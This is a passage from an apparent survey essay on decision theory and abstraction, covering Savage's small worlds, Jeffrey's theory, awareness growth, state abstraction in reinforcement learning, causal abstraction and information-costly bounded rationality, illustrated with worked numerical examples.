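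A common reply is that nobody can leave agency the way one can leave a game of chess. A person who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. He denies that this authority depends on agency validating itself. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. In *What it Takes to Successfully Ground Rationality Norms* (2019), Swanepoel thinks Enoch's question needs a direct answer and that existing accounts don't give one. She proposes that we choose to be agents, and go on choosing it, out of a drive to establish the value of being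 one.

Even if one of these replies succeeds, it may not support the axioms of decision theory. People who violate independence in Allais's problem are plainly acting, and so is an agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's policy. Neither would count as an agent if independence and completeness were essential to agency. One of Swanepoel's tests for a constitutivist account is that agents must be able to violate the norm, and it is hard to see how an account that made completeness essential to agency could pass. Korsgaard's argument is more promising for the requirement to take the means to one's ends, but few decision theorists doubted that requirement.

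### Who decides what the states are?

All three kinds of theory also start from a description of the world that somebody has already chosen. The participant in the LessWrong exchange who grouped them together remarked that they usually don't account for abstractions. This is largely true of the theorems described so far, partly because of the order in which theorists work.

Buchak uses the term "core decision theory" for the utility function, the probability function and the axioms that connect them. The core leaves open how finely to divide outcomes. She discusses Frederic Schick's example of a surgeon operating on a heinous murderer. The surgeon assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", although both describe the same event. Whether he is inconsistent depends on whether these are one outcome or two, and anyone applying the theory has to decide that before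 checking his preferences against the axioms.

The theorems about world models also start from terms that the theorist supplies. Russell and Subramanian start from a machine, a set of environments and a utility function. A bounded-optimal program might well form its own abstractions, but their theory scores only the program's results and doesn't specify which abstractions it should form.

This explains how theorists in all three areas can prove so much without discussing abstraction, but not why they so rarely examine how to choose a world model in the first place, especially since Savage discussed how a simplified small world relates to a larger one.

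### Free information never hurts

A theorem about information explains why an ideal agent would have little use for abstraction. The statistician David Blackwell proved very general results about the value of experiments in the early 1950s, and I. J. Good gave a short argument in 1967. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, and let *b* be the best act given what she knows now. Suppose also that all the possible states are divided into non-overlapping groups, and that before acting she can learn for free which group contains the true state.

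- Without the information, she gets the expected utility of *b*, which is Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*b*, *s*), added up over all states *s*.
- With the information, she can choose a different act for each group *E*. Each group then contributes the largest value of Σ P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) that any act *a* can achieve, adding up only over the states in *E*.

She could still do *b* in every group, so the best act for each group contributes at least as much expected utility as *b* would. The total across groups is therefore at least the expected utility of *b*, and she can't expect to do worse with the information. She expects to do better unless *b* is a best act in every group with nonzero probability.

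Suppose she can win a prize of 1 by guessing which of two equally likely states is true. Telling them apart raises her expected winnings from 0.5 to 1, because she then always guesses correctly. She should therefore make the distinction only if it costs less than 0.5. If it costs 0.6, she is left with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and would do better to guess blindly.

A distinction can also be worth nothing to Nora. When the chance of a jam is 0.35 and half of all jams are slow crawls, driving is worth 7.55 and the train 7. If she learns from a traffic report whether the bridge is jammed, she can drive when it is clear and take the train when it isn't, which is worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 = 8.95. That is 1.4 more than driving without the report, so the report is worth up to 1.4 in time and trouble. Learning whether a jam was a crawl or a standstill would add nothing, because the train is better than driving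 in both cases.

An agent that can observe, remember and calculate without using up any resources can therefore keep every distinction it is able to make. MacDermott's *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* gives the example of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, which can hold every possible model of the world in full detail and consider every consequence of its acts. Such an agent gains nothing by treating different situations as the same.

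The theorem assumes that learning changes only what the agent knows. It therefore doesn't cover Ms Jones, who may not want to know what the other treatment would have done for her, or the evidential agent who pays not to see inside Newcomb's opaque box. These exceptions give reasons to avoid learning particular facts, but not a general account of which distinctions to ignore.

When representing distinctions takes resources, an agent has to choose which ones to make. Neglecting abstraction is therefore most natural in ideal decision theory and least excusable in theories of bounded rationality, where researchers have begun to study how to choose a simplified model. Selection theorems fall in between. Real brains use energy, but the theorems about world models leave out such resource limits. They therefore show that a successful agent must preserve certain distinctions, but not that it will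 discard the others. Nayebi had to *assume* a minimal memory because an agent in his theorems loses nothing by remembering more than it needs.

### Choices that fit more than one model

Many of the theorems are also about choices, and agents with different world models can make the same choices. Suppose one version of Nora distinguishes crawls from standstills, while another puts both in a single category, jams, and gives every jam the average utility of the two. As long as half of all jams are crawls, both versions will make the same choice about any journey where nothing else depends on the difference. Someone who sees only those choices can't tell which version has the finer model.

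A theorist who treats utilities as only a summary of an agent's choices has no reason to ask which abstractions the agent uses. Money pump arguments and the complete class theorem concern patterns of trades and policies, so they are also compatible with many different inner workings.

This explanation works less well for the theorems about world models. Both Nayebi and Richens and colleagues reach conclusions about what an agent knows or remembers, because they test it on many tasks. If someone asked the two Noras to bet on whether the next jam would be a crawl, only the first could answer from her model. The range of choices a theorist considers therefore affects how much the theory implies about what is inside the agent.

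### Where the claim is too strong

Some theories of rational choice do address abstraction, including work in economics, cognitive science and reinforcement learning. Economists who study rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, model people who can take in only limited information and choose what to attend to. In 2022 Mark Ho and colleagues reported that people planning a route through a maze tend to represent the obstacles that affect their route and leave out many of the others. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long worked out when a program can merge states without losing reward.

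The subject isn't entirely missing even from the foundations of agency. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* lists "embedded world-models" among the four main problems of the normative branch. The problem is how an agent with limited space and computing power can model a world that contains it, which is partly a question of what to leave out. The claim that the subject is missing is more plausible for protocol abstractions, such as the ownership of a house. The same LessWrong participant had seen little work on those, though he thought a utility function over whole trajectories could technically handle them.

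## Deciding with a coarse description of the world

In principle, an ideal agent could make a single decision for her whole life by considering every way the world might be and every complete plan for living in it, then picking the best plan. Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, says that his theory strictly applies to this decision, although he calls the task "utterly ridiculous" and notes that nobody can plan even a picnic this way. Real people divide the grand decision into smaller ones, each with a few states and outcomes. Savage calls such a simplified description a small world and asks when someone who reasons within it will get the right answer.

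### Outcomes that are themselves gambles

Savage imagines a man called Jones who can spend $1,000 on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. In Jones's small world, each choice has a certain outcome, such as owning the convertible. In a finer description, owning the convertible is a gamble, because its value depends on events Jones can't be sure of. The convertible is more fragile, and is worth that drawback only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. Either car would be a bad purchase if illness in the family were about to leave him short of money.

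A small-world state is a group of detailed states, and a small-world outcome is a detailed act whose result depends on which detailed state is true. Savage's theory gives each outcome one utility, whichever state it occurs in. This is a problem when an outcome is worth more in some states than in others.

Suppose an umbrella is worth 10 to Nora in rain and 2 in dry weather, and going without one is worth 0. The forecast is equally likely to be bad or good. The probability of rain is 0.8 after a bad forecast and 0.2 after a good one. In Nora's small world, the states are the two forecasts, and the outcomes are having an umbrella and not having one.

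| | Bad forecast (0.5) | Good forecast (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the umbrella is really worth | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| What it is worth in the small world | 6 | 6 |

The small-world figure of 6 is the average of 8.4 and 3.6, so it gives the right value for always taking the umbrella. But if Nora considers taking it only when the forecast is bad, she calculates 0.5 × 6 = 3.0, although this policy is worth 0.5 × 8.4 = 4.2. She would wrongly prefer a raincoat worth 3.5 in all weathers to this policy.

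Savage's condition for a small world to agree with the large one rules this out. For any two small-world outcomes *f* and *g*, and any small-world event *B* with a probability above zero,

E(*f* − *g* | *B*) = E(*f* − *g*),

where E stands for the expected utility in the detailed description. In other words, learning what happened in the small world must not change how much better one outcome is than another. The umbrella is better than no umbrella by 8.4 after a bad forecast but by 6 overall, so the condition fails. Only differences matter. If a bad forecast made Nora's day worse by 5 with or without an umbrella, it would do no harm to her calculation.

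### A small world that passes every test

A small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still fail this condition. Suppose Nora chooses correctly, using the detailed description, while an observer who knows only the small world tries to infer her beliefs from her choices. The axioms require events with very small probabilities, so we add a roulette wheel that has nothing to do with the weather. The observer will find that her preferences satisfy the axioms and that exactly one probability function fits them. Savage's formula for the probability it gives to an event *B* is

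*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*f* − *g* | *B*) / E(*f* − *g*),

where *P* is her actual probability and *f* is an outcome she prefers to *g*. For a bad forecast this comes to 0.5 × 8.4 / 6 = 0.7. The observer concludes that Nora thinks a bad forecast 70% likely, although she thinks it 50% likely. No choice within the small world will expose the mistake, because the wrong probability makes up for the wrong utility. Taking the umbrella only after a bad forecast has an inferred value of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is correct.

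Savage calls a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm. His example is a square in which every point is a detailed state and all points are equally likely. The small-world states are the vertical lines, and the outcomes are nothing or some multiple of a prize whose value varies from point to point. If the prize's value grows in proportion to the distance from the left edge, the agent will appear from her choices to give the right half of the square a probability of ¾ rather than ½.

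The theorem that preferences determine a single probability function therefore holds only for a given small world, and that function may not match what the agent believes.

Savage admits that his condition seems impossible to check without taking the detailed world very seriously, which the small world was meant to avoid. He is confident that the condition holds in some cases. For example, the number drawn in a lottery normally has no effect on how much a car is worth to the winner. He feels that the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm is remote, but he calls the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". That caution seems better justified than his feeling that the danger is remote. Nora can easily see that a forecast affects the value of an umbrella, but she will make the same error without noticing whenever she doesn't suspect such a link.

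Savage gives no rule for choosing a small world, and doubts that a complete and precise rule exists. He thinks the choice is a matter of judgement and experience.

### Finer outcomes bring impossible acts

Nora could correct her small world by treating "umbrella after a bad forecast" and "umbrella after a good forecast" as different outcomes, worth 8.4 and 3.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage's theory needs outcomes to be this specific. For example, someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend has to distinguish lemonade on a hot day from lemonade on a cold one.

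But as the agent describes outcomes in more detail, Savage's theorem requires her to rank a larger number of impossible acts, such as one that would give her lemonade on a hot day if the weather is cold.

The states also have to be independent of her acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit might list the ages she could live to as states, but quitting affects how likely each age is. Savage's theory requires her to use other states, such as the ways her body might respond to smoking. She therefore has to know which states are independent of her acts before she draws up the table, although Savage meant to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

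### Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer at every level of detail

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids both requirements by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which are true or false. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the different ways in which a proposition *p* could be true, listed so that exactly one of them holds if *p* does. The desirability of *p* is

Des(*p*) = Σ P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × Des(*pᵢ*).

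If *p* is the proposition that Nora performs some act, this is the act's evidential expected utility. The *pᵢ* need not be final outcomes or have a fixed value, since the formula applies to each of them in turn.

The proposition that Nora takes her umbrella only after a bad forecast therefore has the same desirability however she divides it up:

| Division | Calculation | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
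| By forecast | 0.5 × 8.4 + 0.5 × 0 | 4.2 |
| By weather | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 4.2 |
| By both | 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 | 4.2 |

In the second row, 8 is the policy's value when it rains, because the forecast was bad on 80% of rainy days and on those days she has an umbrella worth 10. The policy's value on dry days is 0.4, because the forecast was bad on 20% of them and the umbrella is then worth 2.

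To prove this in general, suppose we split one of the ways, *pᵢ*, into two narrower ones, *q* and *r*. Applying the formula to *pᵢ* gives

Des(*pᵢ*) = P(*q* | *pᵢ*) × Des(*q*) + P(*r* | *pᵢ*) × Des(*r*).

In the desirability of *p*, this is multiplied by P(*pᵢ* | *p*). Because *q* can be true only if *pᵢ* is, P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × P(*q* | *pᵢ*) = P(*q* | *p*), and the same holds for *r*. The single term for *pᵢ* therefore equals P(*q* | *p*) × Des(*q*) + P(*r* | *p*) × Des(*r*), which is what *q* and *r* contribute in the finer division. Repeating this step extends the result to any finite refinement. Any two divisions have a common refinement, which we get by combining their distinctions, so they give *p* the same desirability.

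The proof assumes that the desirability of each coarse group is the correct average of its parts, like the utility of 3 that Nora could give "jammed". Jeffrey's theory shows that a coarse description can be harmless, but someone who has only that description may be unable to find the right desirabilities.

### What Jeffrey's theory gives up

One drawback is that an agent's own acts become propositions like any others, so they have probabilities as well as desirabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to assessing one's options from a third-person point of view.

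Another is that preferences reveal less about beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in the 1960s. Unless the agent's preferences are unbounded, the theorem doesn't guarantee a single probability function, or a desirability function that is fixed except for its scale. Consider two people thinking about tomorrow's weather:

| | Probability of sun | Desirability of sun | Probability of rain | Desirability of rain |
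|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 3 | 0.3 | −7 |

Ada thinks rain more likely than sun, and Ben thinks the opposite. Both give tomorrow as a whole a desirability of zero. They rank every proposition built from the weather and some coin tosses in the same order. This is because whenever Ada gives a proposition desirability *v*, Ben gives it 7*v*/(4 + *v*), which rises with *v*. So we can't work out from their preferences which of them thinks rain more likely.

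Savage could distinguish them by offering a prize for sun and then the same prize for rain. That method works only if any outcome can be attached to any state, and this freedom also produces the impossible acts. Economists who want to define beliefs by preferences have therefore mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce thinks we should not expect preferences alone to settle what someone believes. He shows that the probability function becomes unique again if we add conditions on which propositions the agent finds more likely.

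Joyce's position is more convincing for anyone who takes beliefs to be real states of mind. The umbrella example also weakens the case for Savage, because the unique probability an observer derives from choices in a small world can be wrong.

### Why a causal agent has to divide the states with care

Jeffrey's formula evaluates acts as evidence, so causal decision theorists can't accept it as it stands. Lewis's causal formula uses the same probabilities for every act, so it works only if the acts don't influence which state is true.

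With "pass" and "fail" as his states, the student deciding whether to study would get the wrong answer from it. Lewis's causal hypotheses give him suitable states:

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if he studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Studying still comes out at 0.1 and not studying at −0.6. The student can merge the first two states into "passes if he studies", with a probability of 0.9, and the totals stay the same if he averages the utilities within the group. But he can't replace the states with "pass" and "fail", because the middle state belongs under "pass" if he studies and under "fail" if he doesn't. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, Lewis's formula would favour taking one box if the agent used "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as her states.

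A causal theory can have Jeffrey's kind of invariance if it evaluates everything, including the average within each group, using the probabilities that would hold if the agent performed the act. Joyce's 1999 theory takes roughly this approach. The proof for Jeffrey's formula then carries over, because the proof needs only a single consistent set of probabilities for any one act. But to get those probabilities, the agent still has to know what her acts would bring about, which is the same causal knowledge she would need to use Lewis's formula.

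### Possibilities that had never occurred to the agent

An agent may also leave out a possibility because she has never thought of it, rather than because she chose to ignore it. The usual rule for learning doesn't cover this case, because it only tells her how to eliminate possibilities she has already considered.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose a rule for such discoveries. They construct states from the acts and outcomes the agent knows about, and each state specifies an outcome for every act. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states, making nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, making eight.

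The agent can also discover a link between an act and an outcome when she already knew of both. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but assigned zero probability to a connection between them. The usual rule for learning never raises a probability from zero.

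Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose Nora gives a clear bridge a probability of 0.8 and a jam 0.2. She is then indifferent between a prize worth 1 if the bridge is clear and a prize worth 4 if it is jammed. Then it occurs to her for the first time that her car might break down, in which case she would get neither prize. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how she ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. She therefore remains indifferent, so she must still consider a clear bridge four times as likely as a jam. If she gives a breakdown a probability of 0.1, the other two probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18.

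The rule doesn't determine the 0.1 probability, and Nora's decision depends on it. If a breakdown would be as bad as missing the interview, driving is now worth 7.2 and the train is still worth 7, but she should take the train if she thinks a breakdown is more than 12.5% likely. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. That is a fair answer to the charge that their theory is worse than the standard one, but it gives Nora no guidance on the probability that matters most to her decision.

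### When a discovery changes the old probabilities

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't in general require the old ratios to stay fixed, because a discovery can be relevant to possibilities the agent had already considered. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but they had never thought of special relativity. Once Einstein proposed it, they had reason to change their relative confidence in the possible answers.

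The same can happen when a discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. In another of their examples, someone who speaks poor French and German wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so probably picked a film with easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she thinks an easy film 80% likely, and expects thrillers to make up 70% of easy films and 20% of difficult ones. If she first thought the two genres equally likely, her probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

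A defender of the rule could say that the film-goer first becomes aware of the language levels without changing the old ratios, and then revises her beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson object that this revision would be odd because nothing would prompt it. A further problem is that if an agent may make any revision she likes immediately after following the rule, the rule places no limit on what she ends up believing.

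They also consider a weaker rule, under which the agent's new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is true, must equal her old probabilities. When a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely, they still cover every case, so the rule would not let their probabilities change, and the film example is a counterexample to that. They leave open whether the rule holds when a discovery adds wholly new possibilities. They think the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay fixed when the discovery is no evidence for one over the other. Even Nora's breakdown may not meet that condition, because if her car can break down on the bridge, so can other people's, and that would make jams more likely than she had thought.

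Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the original model so that discovering a new outcome can also rule out some old states. This brings the model closer to scientific cases, where a new theory may lead people to abandon an old one.

An agent could prepare for discoveries by including "something else" in every list of states. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that rationality requires this, and question whether such a state has a clear meaning for someone who can't say what it covers. The state would also be hard to use in a decision. Nora could assign a probability of 5% to the unforeseen, but she would also need a utility for driving if the unforeseen happens and another for taking the train.

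### Choices that depend on how someone lists the possibilities

People's judgements can also change when a description mentions possibilities separately, even if it covers the same cases. Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, model an agent who has a different set of preferences for each way of dividing up the states. She gives every event *E* a weight *ν*(*E*). When she sees a list of events *E*₁, …, *Eₙ*, she judges the probability of each one to be its share of the total:

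P(*Eᵢ*) = *ν*(*Eᵢ*) / (*ν*(*E*₁) + … + *ν*(*Eₙ*)).

Ahn and Ergin use the example of two health insurance policies with the same cover. One lists "surgery", while the other lists "laminotomy", an operation on the spine, and "other surgeries". If a customer gives surgery a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 6, they will think surgery 2/8, or 25%, likely when they read the first policy. If they give laminotomy a weight of 1 and other surgeries a weight of 2, they will think surgery 3/9, or 33%, likely when they read the second policy, and may pay more for it. The wording would make no difference if the weights of the parts always added up to the weight of the whole, as probabilities do.

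The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert made a mistake of this kind. He argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 2/3, because there are three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. But the first case covers two of the four equally likely sequences and each of the others covers one, so the chance is 3/4.

Experiments have found similar effects in people who know their subject. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that car mechanics' judgements of why a car won't start depended on whether a list split a component into its parts. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) asked business students at Duke University about the salaries of recent graduates. Dividing the salary ranges differently changed their estimates for Harvard's law school a lot, but changed their estimates for their own programme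 much less.

By the standard of Jeffrey's theory, all these people are making a mistake, because splitting a proposition should not change its probability or desirability. But that standard applies to someone who already knew the parts. A customer who has never heard of a laminotomy may learn from the longer list that there are more reasons for surgery than she realised, and on Steele and Stefánsson's view she may reasonably raise her estimate. People in another experiment had no such excuse. They judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week differently when they thought of the other six days separately, although they already knew what those days were. Ahn and Ergin concede that it is hard to tell from people's choices whether someone had never conceived of a possibility or had merely overlooked it, and their weights could describe either case.

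## Which distinctions an agent can safely ignore

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience. Researchers in AI, statistics and psychology have since worked out criteria for when an agent can treat different situations as the same. Some criteria preserve the rewards the agent can earn, and some preserve what it knows about cause and effect. Others weigh the benefit of a distinction against the resources needed to make it.

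### Merging states without losing reward

Suppose a delivery robot has collected a parcel from the red bay or the blue bay. From either bay, it can take a long corridor to the workshop, which uses battery power worth 1, or a short corridor to the canteen, which uses almost none. Delivering the parcel is worth 10 at the workshop and 4 at the canteen.

| State | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
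| Red bay | long corridor: −1, then the workshop | short corridor: 0, then the canteen |
| Blue bay | long corridor: −1, then the workshop | short corridor: 0, then the canteen |
| Workshop | hand over the parcel: 10 | keep it: 0 |
| Canteen | hand over the parcel: 4 | keep it: 0 |

The robot can earn at most 9, by taking the long corridor and handing over the parcel. It doesn't need to remember which bay it came from, because each corridor deducts the same amount from its reward and leads to the same room whichever bay it starts in. It can therefore treat the two bays as one and still earn 9.

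The robot can't safely merge the workshop and the canteen, even though handing over the parcel is the best act in both. If it merged them, both corridors would seem to lead to the same place, and the short one would look better by 1 whatever payment the robot expected there. The robot would then end up in the canteen with 4, a loss of 5.

Reinforcement learning researchers call a task like this a Markov decision process, or MDP, meaning that the reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the act. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the merging rules others had proposed into five types. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises what they proved. The table runs from the strictest rule to the loosest. The value of an act includes later rewards.

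| States may merge if they share | Is the best plan for the merged task also best for the real one? |
|---|---|
| the reward of every act, and its chances of leading to each group of states | yes |
| the value of every act, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | yes |
| the value of every act, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes |
| the best act and its value | yes |
| the best act | not always |

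Even the strictest rule allows an agent to merge the two bays. The workshop and the canteen share only their best act, so only the loosest rule allows an agent to merge them. If an agent learns by trial and error after merging states under the loosest rule, it can settle on a policy worse than the best one.

Looser rules give smaller models but are harder to apply. An agent can check the strictest rule by comparing rewards and probabilities. The last three rules refer to optimal behaviour, so the agent may have to solve the task before it can tell which states to merge, even though the purpose of merging them is to make the task easier to solve.

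### States that are only roughly alike

In many environments no two states are exactly alike, so an exact rule merges nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study rules that merge states if they are similar enough. In their setting, each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. An agent's total discounted reward is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

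Suppose the agent merges two states only if the value of every act, with optimal behaviour afterwards, differs by at most ε between them. Abel and his co-authors prove that it loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

by following the best plan for the merged task.

If γ is 0.9, the agent's total reward is at most 10. With ε at 0.01, it loses at most 0.02/0.01 = 2, a fifth of that maximum. With ε at 0.05, the bound is 10, the same as the maximum, so it rules nothing out. More patient agents need finer distinctions, since small errors can add up over more steps. At γ = 0.99 the maximum is 100, and the bound reaches it when ε is only 0.005.

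To use this rule, the agent still needs at least a good estimate of the optimal values. A second rule avoids this by merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε, but its bound is much weaker:

2ε(1 + γ(*N* − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where *N* is the number of states. For 100 states, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this comes to about 1,800, although the agent can't lose more than 10. The bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. So the rule that is easier to check guarantees almost nothing unless the states are nearly identical.

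These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be far smaller. In simulations of several tasks, Abel and colleagues found that approximate merging could shrink a task while the agent kept most of its reward.

### Keeping cause and effect intact

A doctor may want to know how a diet will affect a patient, regardless of what anyone decides to do about it. For this purpose, a simplified description must correctly predict the effects of interventions.

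*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a medical example of ignoring a distinction that matters. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol made heart disease more likely, while others found the opposite. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective, so diets that raise the total can have opposite effects on the heart depending on which of the two they raise.

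Rubenstein and his co-authors generalize this into a test that compares two routes from a detailed intervention to a coarse prediction. A diet that raises LDL is an example of a detailed intervention.

- On one route, we work out its effects in the detailed model, and then translate them into coarse terms.
- On the other, we first translate the diet into coarse terms, as "raise total cholesterol", and then work out the effects in the coarse model.

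The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every intervention we allow, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. No model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can meet this condition if we allow both diets, because both translate to the same intervention on total cholesterol but have different effects on heart disease. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't produce a valid model either.

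*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a simplified model of the same case, in which each kind of cholesterol is either low (0) or high (1):

| LDL | HDL | Total | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

Someone with a total of 1 has a 10% or a 90% chance of disease, depending on whether their HDL or their LDL is high. A better abstraction for this model would be whether the patient has both high LDL and low HDL. This variable preserves everything in the table that matters for the disease, even though it has only two values and the total has three. Total cholesterol fails because it groups together patients with different risks, and using more groups wouldn't necessarily fix that.

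It is also unclear what it would mean to change total cholesterol directly. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the total as the sum of LDL, HDL and VLDL. Suppose a patient's levels are 130, 50 and 20, for a total of 200. To set the total to 220, we have to change at least one of the three. LDL might rise to 150, which would be bad for the patient, or HDL might rise to 70, which would be good.

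Sometimes the only available data use a bad grouping. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) allows for this with "projected abstractions", which treat the lost information as part of the unexplained factors outside the model. In the table, if half of the people with a total of 1 have each mix, we could say that a total of 1 leads to disease half the time. As with giving "jammed" the average utility of crawls and standstills, the average is right only for those proportions. For a diet that raises LDL alone, the prediction of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.4. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls such a mismatch between the two routes the abstraction error.

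### What the agent can do affects what it can ignore

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the two-route test is too easy to pass. Suppose two models each have only one possible outcome, and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. We can then translate every state of the first model into the outcome of the second, and vice versa. This makes each model an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes the weather and the other a chess game.

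Beckers and Halpern add conditions to exclude such cases. The match must hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. Every coarse state must correspond to at least one detailed state. The translation of states must determine the translation of interventions, so that nobody can choose the latter separately for convenience. In the version they expect to be most useful in practice, each coarse variable also summarises its own separate set of detailed variables.

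Even under these conditions, whether an abstraction is good depends on which interventions matter. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign in favour can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group is equally likely to respond to the advertisements. A coarse model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict the effect of any advertising plan correctly. But if someone could bribe voter 3, the coarse model would have no intervention corresponding to the bribe.

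The same is true of cholesterol. If all of a doctor's patients had the same HDL and her only drug changed LDL, total cholesterol would be a good variable for her to use. It would no longer be good enough if she could also prescribe a drug that raised HDL.

A causal abstraction can therefore be safe for one agent and misleading for another, even if they have the same environment and goals. Whether merging by rewards is safe also depends on the available acts. If the robot could use a lift that stops only at the red bay, it would have to tell the bays apart.

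### When distinctions have a price

The criteria so far favour smaller models without measuring the size of the advantage. If keeping distinctions used no resources, an ideal agent could keep them all, by the theorem about free information. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a theory that deducts an amount from the agent's expected utility for each bit of information it uses. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) recovers ordinary expected utility maximisation when the deduction is negligible. In his thesis, Ortega derived the trade-off between utility and information from axioms about utility.

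In this theory the agent starts with a habit, which is a probability for each act before it has looked at the world. It can then adapt its behaviour to the state it finds, but it pays more the further it departs from the habit. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, let the agent also choose the best habit to start from. It then maximises

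Σ P(*w*) × P(*a* | *w*) × U(*w*, *a*) − (1/β) × I(*W*; *A*).

The sum over all states *w* and acts *a* is the agent's expected utility. I(*W*; *A*) is the mutual information between state and act, which measures how closely the agent's acts depend on the state. It is zero for an agent that behaves the same way in every state. For each unit of information, 1/β is subtracted from the expected utility.

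Genewein and his co-authors use the example of a shop's recommender system, which sees what a customer has bought and suggests another item. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories, such as fruit and baking, and the categories belong to two departments, electrical goods and food. The ideal suggestion, such as cream for someone who has bought strawberries, has a utility of 3. The best-selling item in the right category has a utility of 2.2, and the best-selling item in the right department has 1.6.

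Comparing four simple rules shows the effect of the price. Suppose all 13 purchases are equally likely and a suggestion from the wrong group is worth nothing. The last four columns give each rule's average utility after subtracting the price of its information.

| Rule | Average utility | Bits needed | 0.1 per bit | 0.5 per bit | 0.7 per bit | 0.8 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal item | 3.00 | 3.70 | 2.63 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
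| Category best-seller | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Department best-seller | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Always the food best-seller | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When the penalty for using information is small, the system should distinguish all 13 purchases. As the penalty grows, it should distinguish only the four categories, then only the two departments, and finally nothing. Genewein and colleagues also let the system randomise, and they found much the same progression, with abrupt changes from one level to the next.

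These groups depend on what the distinctions are worth to the agent, so a group can contain purchases that don't resemble each other. But the researchers supplied the category and department best-sellers as options and assigned their utilities. The theory explains when the system should use each level, but not where the levels come from.

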